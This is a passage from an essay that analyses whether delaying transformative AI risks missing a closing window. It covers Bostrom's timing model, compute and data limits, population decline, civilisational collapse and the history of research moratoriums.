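The model also counts only how long and how well people live. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people alive today want humanity to continue after them, and they can want this without holding the impersonal view. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another and argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren. But both groups may want humanity to survive, so that wish would not cancel out. Bostrom said that it belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for later work.

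Even a modest concern for later generations delays the launch date considerably. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% gaining 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the 97% marks the point at which life expectancy stops rising in a model that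 leaves out fairness, risk aversion and much else, and was never a recommendation. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers match. Bostrom is right about what the calculation proves, but the objection still shows that expected life-years alone cannot settle the question.

Haggstrom suspects that restricting the analysis to existing people gives Bostrom a way to disown its conclusions whenever anyone challenges them. Bostrom does at least state the restriction openly, in the subtitle and the abstract, and he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He has since said that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more complex morality, not as the whole truth. Haggstrom is right that some cases in the paper favour an immediate launch at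 a 95% risk. In the basic model, however, this happens only if safety research removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year. If it removed 1% a year, the best choice at the same starting risk would be to wait about 31 years.

### A cost of delay

For an individual, death fits the closure, timing and permanence premises almost perfectly. People have to be alive to benefit from transformative AI, some would die during a delay, and they wouldn't get a second chance. But humanity's window stays open, because others can replace today's researchers when they die.

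The deaths therefore count against delay even if no window is closing. In the formulas, the deaths enter through m0 and the closing window enters through h, so anyone who also includes the deaths in h will count them twice and launch too early.

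## Whether chips, power, money or data will run out

Unlike individual deaths, a shortage of chips, electricity, money or training data could in principle close humanity's window to build transformative AI, because every developer needs all four. But a shortage would be a reason to hurry only if it stopped developers rather than just slowing them, and if it began after transformative AI would arrive with hurrying but before it would arrive without.

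### Why compute has grown faster than chips have improved

Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the largest systems for training AI grew about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Developers made up the difference by spending about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before (2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5). A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and one from the 2026 generation costs at least $22 billion.

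Spending cannot grow at that rate for long without taking up the whole economy. A shortage of chips or electricity may limit growth sooner, even if developers have money to spend. Once developers can no longer raise their budgets, compute grows only about as fast as chips improve.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would probably arrive either this decade or much later, because developers were using up gains they could not repeat. They could raise budgets from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions only once, and switch from general-purpose chips to chips designed for AI only once. His argument is now mostly of historical interest, because later forecasts quantified the slower period that would follow.

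The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 calculation. Six years of growth at the fast rate, from 2022 to 2028, would make training systems roughly 2,000 times more powerful. If spending then stayed flat, growth would slow to 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 23 years, until about 2050. That date is sensitive to the assumption about spending.

| Spending after 2028 | Yearly growth in compute | Time for another 2,000-fold increase |
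|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.4-fold | 23 years |
| Up 10% a year | 1.5-fold | 18 years |
| Up 25% a year | 1.75-fold | 14 years |
| Up 50% a year | 2.1-fold | 10 years |
| Up 150% a year, as before | 3.5-fold | 6 years |

Chips might also improve more slowly than the table assumes. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, so flat sales could slow progress. If a dollar bought only 20% more computing power each year, the wait under flat spending would grow to about 42 years. Competition could help by cutting the large profit margins of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. But that gain comes only once, and even a 60% cut in the cost of a system would shorten the wait by less than three years.

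### Spending, power and chips in 2026

If the old trend continued, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which looked barely affordable in 2025 but looks less extreme now. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money.

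If the trend continued, a single training system would cost about $770 billion by 2030, more than the four companies will spend on everything they build in 2026. If their combined spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of the world's present output. Spending growth will therefore have to slow within a few years, unless AI enlarges the economy enough to fund it.

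Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, forecast in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of compute before money ran out. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay, so they fund a smaller step, see what it earns and decide on the next. Larger steps take longer: a developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

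Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a system and using it. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its yearly spending on compute had grown 2.2-fold. Simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, but accounting for the longer lead times moved the date to around 2035.

Spending has since grown faster than that. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. At that rate, ignoring lead times, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute in 2029, about a year and a half earlier than at the 2.2-fold rate. This doesn't refute the forecast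 of 2035, because the delays that matter most apply to investments of $300 billion or more, and no developer has invested that much yet.

The leading developers can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic added compute faster than the industry in 2025. Their share cannot keep rising indefinitely, so growth in the total supply is a better guide to the long run. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace is easing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

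Raw computing power understates how much work the new chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Power supply will probably slow the largest projects, though the world as a whole has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projects that AI data centres will use between 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030. The difficulty is getting gigawatts to one place quickly, and local votes against data centres may make this harder. Developers can partly avoid the problem by spreading work over several sites. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, includes a forecast of 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, where the trend implied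 5 gigawatts. The 5-gigawatt systems would follow between 2029 and 2031, a delay of one to three years.

Customers already feel a different kind of shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. This will probably make the best models more expensive and move everyday users to smaller ones. But soaring demand also gives investors a reason to build more capacity, so this shortage doesn't look much like a closing window.

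### Training text

Large language models first learn by predicting text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers might use up the stock of high-quality text by 2026. In 2024 they revised the estimate to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers can use carefully filtered web pages and train on the same text more than once.

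Training data is in short supply. The largest datasets that developers disclosed in 2025 held about 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A model that made the best use of 2026 computing power might need about 400 trillion. In small experiments, repeating text up to five times works nearly as well as adding new text, which would stretch 40 trillion tokens to the equivalent of 200 trillion. A 2028 model might need 1,400 trillion, far more than repetition could supply.

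Developers have since found a way to turn compute into training data. A model attempts a mathematical or programming problem with a checkable answer many times, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can also keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that data would not run out by 2030 even if human text did, because this kind of synthetic data, together with images and video, could fill the gap.

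In 2025 there was a good reason to doubt this. Reinforcement learning might only have made models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, in which case the original text would still have capped their abilities. Results since then count against such a low cap. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability have risen faster since developers added reasoning to their models in late 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. The evidence is weaker for work that nobody can check automatically, such as business strategy, and a lack of good data could hold AI back there for longer.

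If developers run out of new text, they still have their existing text and the models they trained on it.

### A collapse in investment

Investors could lose confidence in any year, and a crash would do wider damage now than it would have a few years ago. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. There was little sign of a crash in late October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described both demand for AI and spending on it as very high.

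The dot-com crash gives some idea of what might follow. Around 2000, the largest telecoms ventures, such as Global Crossing, cost $10 billion to $14 billion each, or up to $26 billion in 2025 prices. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but its cables stayed in place and the internet kept growing. By 2025, a single large cloud company could spend about $80 billion a year.

A similar crash in AI would probably bankrupt some developers and keep the largest projects below their old peak for years, perhaps a decade. The big cloud companies have other income and could carry on at a lower level, and anyone could buy the failed companies' chips cheaply. A second crash might follow, but the window would close only if investors permanently refused to fund a technology that already earns money.

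### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. A war that halted its factories in Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of new chips at once, which a shortage of money or electricity is unlikely to do.

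If a blockade left the factories intact, production could restart once trade resumed, but if the war destroyed them, other countries would have to replace them. Epoch AI estimates that in peacetime, upgrading an existing factory takes about two years and building a cutting-edge one takes four to five. Both would probably take longer after a war, because the builders might lack TSMC's engineers and would all order machines from the same few suppliers. One new factory would also replace only part of the lost output.

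Chips that TSMC had already delivered would keep working, and most of them are far from Taiwan. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. So developers would keep roughly the compute they had when the war began, minus any chips that wore out.

An invented example shows how much this risk should affect the best date. Suppose that such a war has a 3% chance of starting each year and would stop all progress towards transformative AI for seven years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a seven-year interruption would reduce the future's value by about 0.7%. Under the earlier launch rule, with a starting risk of 30% that falls by about 10% a year, the best wait shrinks from 34 years to 32. The interruption matters more on the person-affecting view, because about one in twenty people alive today would die during those seven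 years. Building chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the danger without making the transition riskier, so the argument's premise that no alternative exists is also doubtful.

### Slower growth is not loss

In most of these cases, compute keeps growing, but more slowly. In the worst cases, it stops growing for some years. The closure premise requires developers to lose something they need, but they already own a large amount of compute.

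Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is under way. If chip production stopped tomorrow, a training run could in principle still become 40 times larger by taking over the rest. Training runs have recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so this would allow more than two years of growth at the same rate. In practice, the chips belong to rival companies and serve paying customers, so nobody could use them all. But a government that thought it was about to lose the chance to build the technology could requisition a good part of them.

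The existing chips could also do a lot of useful work. The latest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the total supply. According to the article on the compute crunch, these chips alone could run a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) fast enough to produce 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth, depending on the length of the requests.

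Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Better hardware accounts for some of that fall, and the rest would continue even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The best objection is that better algorithms also depend on growing compute. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and some methods work only at a large scale. Epoch AI accepts both points and expects fewer or smaller experiments if compute growth slows. A long halt in chip production would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. But recent evidence suggests that the link is loose. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain why Anthropic's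 models began to improve more quickly in October 2025. METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

A material shortage could close humanity's window only if the world stopped making advanced chips for so long that the existing ones wore out and people forgot how to make more. Phones and ordinary computers need advanced chips too, so chip makers would still have customers even if the AI business failed completely.

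### One forecast, two policies

People who accept the same forecast of slowing growth can draw opposite conclusions from it. If transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest model, developers would get there in five and a half years at 3.5-fold annual growth, with less than two years for each tenfold increase. At 1.4-fold annual growth, they would need about 20 years, with nearly seven for each tenfold increase.

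Someone who worries that another window will close during those 20 years has a reason to finish while growth is fast. But delaying until growth slows would give safety researchers seven years to study each generation of models before a much stronger one arrived, so someone more worried about the transition has a reason to wait.

Compute is growing quickly because budgets are rising from a low level towards a ceiling. Both conclusions mistakenly treat this fast growth as tied to particular years. If a pause interrupts the rise, developers can resume it at the old speed when the pause ends. Waiting therefore forfeits fast growth, as advocates of hurry fear, only if investors lose interest in the meantime. Waiting also does not guarantee a slow approach. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, the result is an overhang, and if they stop, the fast growth is still to come. A government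 that wants the slow approach would have to limit the growth of compute after the pause as well as during it.

### The dates side by side

| Limit | When it might begin | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets level off | Around 2028 to 2031 | Indefinitely, but compute still grows about 1.4-fold a year |
| Longer construction times | Gradually, as projects grow | A trillion-dollar cluster arrives about five years late |
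| Human text runs short | 2026 to 2032 | Permanently, but developers can use other data |
| Investment collapses | Any year | Years, perhaps a decade |
| War destroys Taiwan's chip factories | Any year | At least four to five years |

The latest forecasts put very capable AI near the beginning of these ranges or before them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI would very likely be transformative once people put it to use. Their forecast that AI will replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 does not depend on compute growing faster. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in AI's research judgement reaches that point by the end of 2027, and an extrapolation of how much researchers say AI speeds up their work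 reaches it in mid-2028.

Two of these forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), wrote in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. They expected this to slow progress, before counting any help from AI in research. By November that help looked much larger than they had expected. Under their model, the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimates had less than a 4% chance.

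These forecasts deserve some caution because much of the evidence comes from one company. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. A figure of 1.1 would mean there has been hardly any acceleration to extrapolate.

If the forecasts are right, a crash and a war are the only items in the table that could plausibly happen before transformative AI arrives and stop developers for years. Hurrying would bring transformative AI forward by months, so it would avoid only the small chance of a crash or war in those months. If the forecasts are wrong and transformative AI needs several more tenfold increases in compute, it could arrive as late as the 2040s. Material limits would still only slow it, but a project that takes decades also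 needs a steady supply of researchers and an economy able to pay for them.

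## Whether shrinking populations or collapse could end the chance

People can find new investors after a crash and rebuild chip factories after a war. A window could stay closed for much longer if humanity lost the ability to do research, either because the population shrank for centuries or civilisation collapsed.

### Hanson's deadline

Robin Hanson argues in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that cheap human-level AI has to arrive before a shrinking economy halts innovation for centuries. He expects world population to peak in about thirty years and the economy to then shrink along with it. He therefore thinks policies that slow AI make this deadline harder to meet.

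To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson assumes that the economy grows at its usual pace until the peak and then shrinks exponentially for ever. He measures innovation by total output. If output halves every H years after the peak, all of it together adds up to H/ln 2 times the output of the peak year. An economy that instead kept doubling every D years would produce (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) times that amount in T years. Setting the two equal gives

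T = D × log2(1 + H/D).

T is the number of extra years of ordinary growth that would yield as much innovation as the whole decline. The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980 (D), and a fertility rate of 1.48 children per woman would halve the population every two generations, or 60 years (H). With these values, the formula gives T = 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak makes 73 years' worth of innovation, as much as uninterrupted growth would bring by about 2097.

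| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation left, in years of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 92 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 for the last row, but his other two figures imply a replacement rate of 2.1, which makes it 1.77.)

These are not calendar years, because innovation slows during the decline. In the middle row, an invention that needs 50 years' worth of innovation arrives after about 63 calendar years. One that needs 60 years' worth takes a century, one that needs 70 takes two centuries, and one that needs 74 never arrives.

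The same arithmetic applies to a halt. The economy is much smaller now than it will be at the peak, so the next ten years contribute little to the total. If AI research always took the same share of output, stopping it for those ten years would lose 4.6% of all the AI research humanity would ever do, and would cut the 73 years' worth to just under 72. Hanson is right that a halt makes the deadline harder to meet, but on his assumptions a ten-year halt would make humanity miss it only if AI needed between just under 72 and 73 years' worth of innovation.

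### The empty planet

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, derives a similar limit from standard growth theory. His simplest model has three equations:

Y = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N

N = N0 × exp(−ηt)

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and N is the population, which starts at N0 and shrinks at a yearly rate η. The parameter σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and α measures how good people are at finding them. As N falls, so does the growth rate of A, and income per person levels off at exp(g/η) times its present level, where g is its current growth rate. If g and η are both 1%, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's level.

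A second version allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The growth rate of A becomes α × N^λ × A^(−β), where a λ below one means researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a higher β means each advance makes the next one harder. Case studies suggest a β of about 2 or 3. With the same 1% rates, income stops growing at only 60% to 90% above today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

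Jones's model also has a point of no return. A society can avoid stagnation by adopting policies that raise fertility, but if it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy will not prevent it. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas an extra child might contribute hardly matter. That point is a long way off in his example, where productivity initially grows by 2% a year.

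The stagnation comes from a population that keeps falling, not from a small one. In these models, a constant population keeps finding ideas forever, and living standards rise without limit, although ever more slowly if ideas are getting harder to find. This helps settle a dispute between Hanson and his readers. When he argued in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that innovation would stop, one reader objected that it would only slow down. The reader is right about any single year, but if the population never stops falling, the ideas found each year add up to a finite total, and inventions beyond that total are never made.

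If the decline ends, there is no such ceiling and the window stays open, though progress could be very slow. Suppose the population peaks at ten billion, halves five times in 300 years and then holds steady at about 300 million. On Hanson's assumptions, the world economy would then be about 7% as large as today's, and it would take more than 130 years to produce as much innovation as the world now produces in ten years.

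### Whether fertility will recover

Recent evidence gives little reason to expect a quick rebound. In their 2026 paper *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). Using data from 236 countries since 1950, they separated a worldwide component of fertility from national trends. The worldwide component peaked in 1978. National trends are now driving fertility down, with 219 of them negative and none levelling off. They doubt that any economic force will push fertility back to 2.1 children per woman.

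In their conclusion, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick predict a small rebound at most. They expect fertility to stay near one child per woman in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps hold near 1.5 in northern Europe. If fertility settled at 1.2 worldwide, the population would halve about every 37 years, and Hanson's formula would leave 62 years' worth of innovation instead of 73.

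Hanson has good support for a long decline, but much less for one that lasts many centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that they do not know whether fertility will recover, and that AI or a change in the population's make-up could change the outlook. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group like that began as 1% of humanity and doubled every 25 years while everyone else halved every 60, it would be the majority after about 117 years. Its children might not keep their parents' habits, and they might not become scientists. Still, a decline can last for thousands of years only if every such group eventually stops growing.

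A long decline would also be dangerous in itself. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction, because a threat that a larger one would survive could wipe it out.

### Whether fewer people means less innovation

Hanson uses population as a stand-in for the size of the economy. The strongest evidence against doing so is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which compares birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. A birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with 26.8% higher GDP per working-age adult, enough to leave total GDP about the same. Countries with lower birth rates also produced more labour-saving patents and had faster productivity growth. The economists conclude that firms developed and adopted new technology because young workers were scarce.

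They used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of scarcer young workers from that of a smaller population. Military deaths, which mostly removed young workers, predict higher GDP per worker later, while total war deaths predict lower GDP per worker. A smaller population does not seem to help in itself. South Korea fits the general pattern so far. According to an interviewer in Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, its working-age population fell by roughly two million in six years while output growth remained quite high.

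This evidence weakens Hanson's argument without refuting it. It comes from decades in which world population was growing, so a country with few births could use ideas found elsewhere, which it could not count on if the whole world were shrinking. The estimate for total GDP is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from 22% less output to 30% more. A reader of Overcoming Bias noted that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, but a single catastrophe on one continent differs from a worldwide decline that continues for generations.

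A world with a shrinking population could also put a larger share of its people into research. If the population halved every 60 years, a tenfold increase in that share would keep the number of researchers constant for about 200 years. Hanson doubts that policy can achieve much here, because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation with little success.

His point about economies of scale is better. A growing economy favours technologies with high fixed costs and low costs per unit, and a shrinking one would lose some of them. Advanced chips are an example, since a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars needs a huge market. Computing could therefore become expensive while the economy was still large.

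AI changes the argument because Hanson's deadline applies to research done by people. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones explains that once machines do all the research, growth depends on capital, and people can always build more capital from what the economy produces. If some essential tasks still need humans, those tasks limit how fast the economy can grow. But even partial automation helps, because it lets each remaining researcher do more, and the software does not disappear when the population falls.

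Hanson thought reaching human-level AI before the decline would be quite a challenge, but AI is already doing a growing share of AI research. Even if the forecasts that it will replace the best human researchers in 2027 are several decades too early, the timing premise fails for population decline. In Hanson's middle case, the world economy would stay larger than it is today until about 2129. The longest wait in the earlier example, 34 years with no closure hazard, would end around 2060, when the economy would still be about 93% of its peak size. Population decline could close the window only if AI stalled far short of human ability, or governments held it back, for most of a century.

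### Talent in the next few years

People who worry about a shortage of AI talent are usually thinking of nearer-term problems, such as strict visa rules or a few companies employing most of the experts. These problems affect who builds transformative AI. A researcher who cannot get an American visa can work in another country, and if a leading company failed, its rivals would hire its staff. A country could lose its lead this way, and progress might slow for a year or two while people moved and new teams formed.

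Humanity would lose its chance to build transformative AI only if the necessary skills disappeared everywhere faster than the remaining experts could teach them, and a visa rule cannot cause that. The concentration of expertise would matter more if crucial methods existed only inside one company and a disaster killed its staff and destroyed its records. Even then, outsiders would know that the methods had existed and could try to rediscover them.

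### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a general reason to think that most closures only delay a technology. According to the conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Choices about research funding change when capabilities arrive and in what order. If people neglect a technology, general progress may eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or they may reach the same capability by another route.

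Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. If transformative AI were like that, hurrying would be pointless because there would be no window to miss. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent ban on AI would have this effect.

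The conjecture could also be true and still not be reassuring, because research might effectively cease. Jones's Empty Planet comes close to this, since people never stop looking for ideas but the total they will ever find is limited. A global collapse would stop research much more suddenly.

The conjecture sets no date, so it is reassuring on the impersonal view but little help to people alive today.

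### Recovering from collapse

Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, but that does not make one likely. Bostrom notes that every past collapse has been local, while other societies carried on. He accepts that a global collapse is possible, but finds it hard to think of a plausible one that humanity would survive but never recover from. He also doubts that civilisation would keep collapsing and recovering forever, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced society, however it was organised, but never strong enough to kill everyone.

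Luisa Rodriguez tried to quantify recovery in a draft from 2019 and 2020. She considered survivors who had lost both industry and farming. She was not very worried about farming, because people invented it independently in several regions once the climate became stable. Industry is harder to judge, since the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of resources, institutions and culture.

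Rodriguez guesses that if history started again, the conditions for industry would take about 10,000 years to arise, or 90,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Survivors of a collapse would have advantages the first farmers lacked, including books, engines to take apart and large amounts of ready-made material. She estimates that these would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. Assuming a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

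Those percentages look more reassuring than they should because they leave out the chance of stagnation. They give the chance that humanity survives until the recovery, assuming a recovery comes by then. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

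Fuel is the other serious obstacle. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that survivors would have to follow a different path the second time because people have already extracted the easily accessible oil. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) asked whether they could manage without coal, oil and gas altogether. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization From Scratch* reports his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

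The difficulty is mostly heat. People need very high temperatures to smelt metal and to make glass, cement and artificial fertiliser. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can drive some industrial processes, but Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, which reprints part of Dartnell's essay, explains that they can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Dartnell's best suggestion is to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from renewable sources. The philosopher William MacAskill, who recommended the essay in 2022, also saw the exhaustion of fossil fuels as the case where recovery would be in doubt.

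Fuel shortages would probably slow recovery rather than prevent it. Rodriguez expects scarcer natural resources to slow survivors down and leftover tools and knowledge to speed them up. Building advanced chips would take far longer than restarting basic industry, but a society that had regained industry and kept growing would face no obvious permanent barrier to making them.

This risk should change the best date only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a global collapse has a 0.1% chance each year and one collapse in ten is permanent, which is more pessimistic than Rodriguez's range. The loss from waiting then rises from 0.1% to 0.11% of the future's value a year, and the best wait in the earlier example falls from 34 years to 33. On the person-affecting view, every long collapse counts as permanent, but a 0.1% annual risk is still small compared with the roughly 0.8% of people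 who die each year anyway.

Anyone more worried than that has safer options than hurrying. Governments could store seeds, tools and technical manuals in many places, and leave some easily mined coal in the ground for survivors to use. These measures would help after a nuclear war or a pandemic without making the transition to transformative AI more dangerous.

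## Whether a pause could become a permanent ban

Governments could close the window by permanently banning the work, even while chips, money and researchers were plentiful. Matthew Barnett examined this danger in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) and put the chance of a long halt at between 10% and 50%.

Barnett's estimate covers much more than permanent bans. He counted any legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed expiry date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. A ban that began in 2030 and ended in 2045 could count, so the chance of a permanent ban must be lower than his estimate, probably much lower.

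Barnett saw three routes to a long halt. Governments might ban AI explicitly, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary halt. Or they might allow AI in principle but set safety rules that no developer could meet.

Barnett thought governments would extend a temporary halt by default. Many people fear an AI that hides its intentions even under scrutiny, and nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't doing this. If governments demanded proof, he doubted that developers could supply it within decades. People with other motives, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might also campaign to keep the halt. And if unused chips piled up during the halt, governments might not dare to lift it. One reader answered that a pause of decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. That may be so, but only if governments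 lift the pause once they are that sure.

### Halts that ended and halts that lasted

Barnett supports his estimate with earlier moratoriums, some of which fit his argument better than others.

In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the work resumed under official guidelines. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017, after setting up a procedure for reviewing proposals. Barnett lists both as halts that ended quickly, though a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments in 2025.

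Barnett says the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests permanent, but he leaves out that the moratorium had already collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. The treaty lasted partly because it let both countries keep testing underground, so the treaty is better evidence that governments will keep a ban when they can still get most of what they want.

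The closest example of a lasting worldwide ban is the one on human cloning. Many countries forbid it, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby. The related ban on editing genes that children inherit has held less well. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison.

One of Barnett's readers cited human cloning as proof that a taboo can hold back a technology without a police state. Barnett replied that AI would be much harder to stigmatise, and he doubted that many people feel disgust at a chatbot. He added that several rich companies are already trying to build AI, that the payoff is larger and comes sooner, and that the chips used for AI also run video games. He also argued that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas anyone who trained a human-level AI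 once could copy it cheaply.

Germany's nuclear moratorium is the clearest example of a temporary halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered its oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and the country's last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium mostly revived an existing policy.

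Barnett's example of rules too strict to meet is nuclear power in the United States, where it is legal to build reactors but capacity has hardly grown since 1990. He blames this in part on regulators. One reader put more weight on cost overruns and poor project management, and noted that nuclear companies were investing in small, factory-built reactors instead of spending most of their money fighting the rules. Barnett answered that this didn't contradict his claim, since he had written "in part". The example is weak evidence, because costs alone might have produced a similar result.

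| Halt | Did it last? | Who wanted the work back? | What could they do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Many biologists | Very little |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | No, but a new halt followed in 2025 | Some virologists | Safer virus research |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | No | The American and Soviet militaries | Very little |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Yes | Few governments | Test underground |
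| Human cloning | Yes | Hardly anyone | Use other fertility treatments |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Yes, in Germany | Power companies and some voters | Use other sources of electricity |

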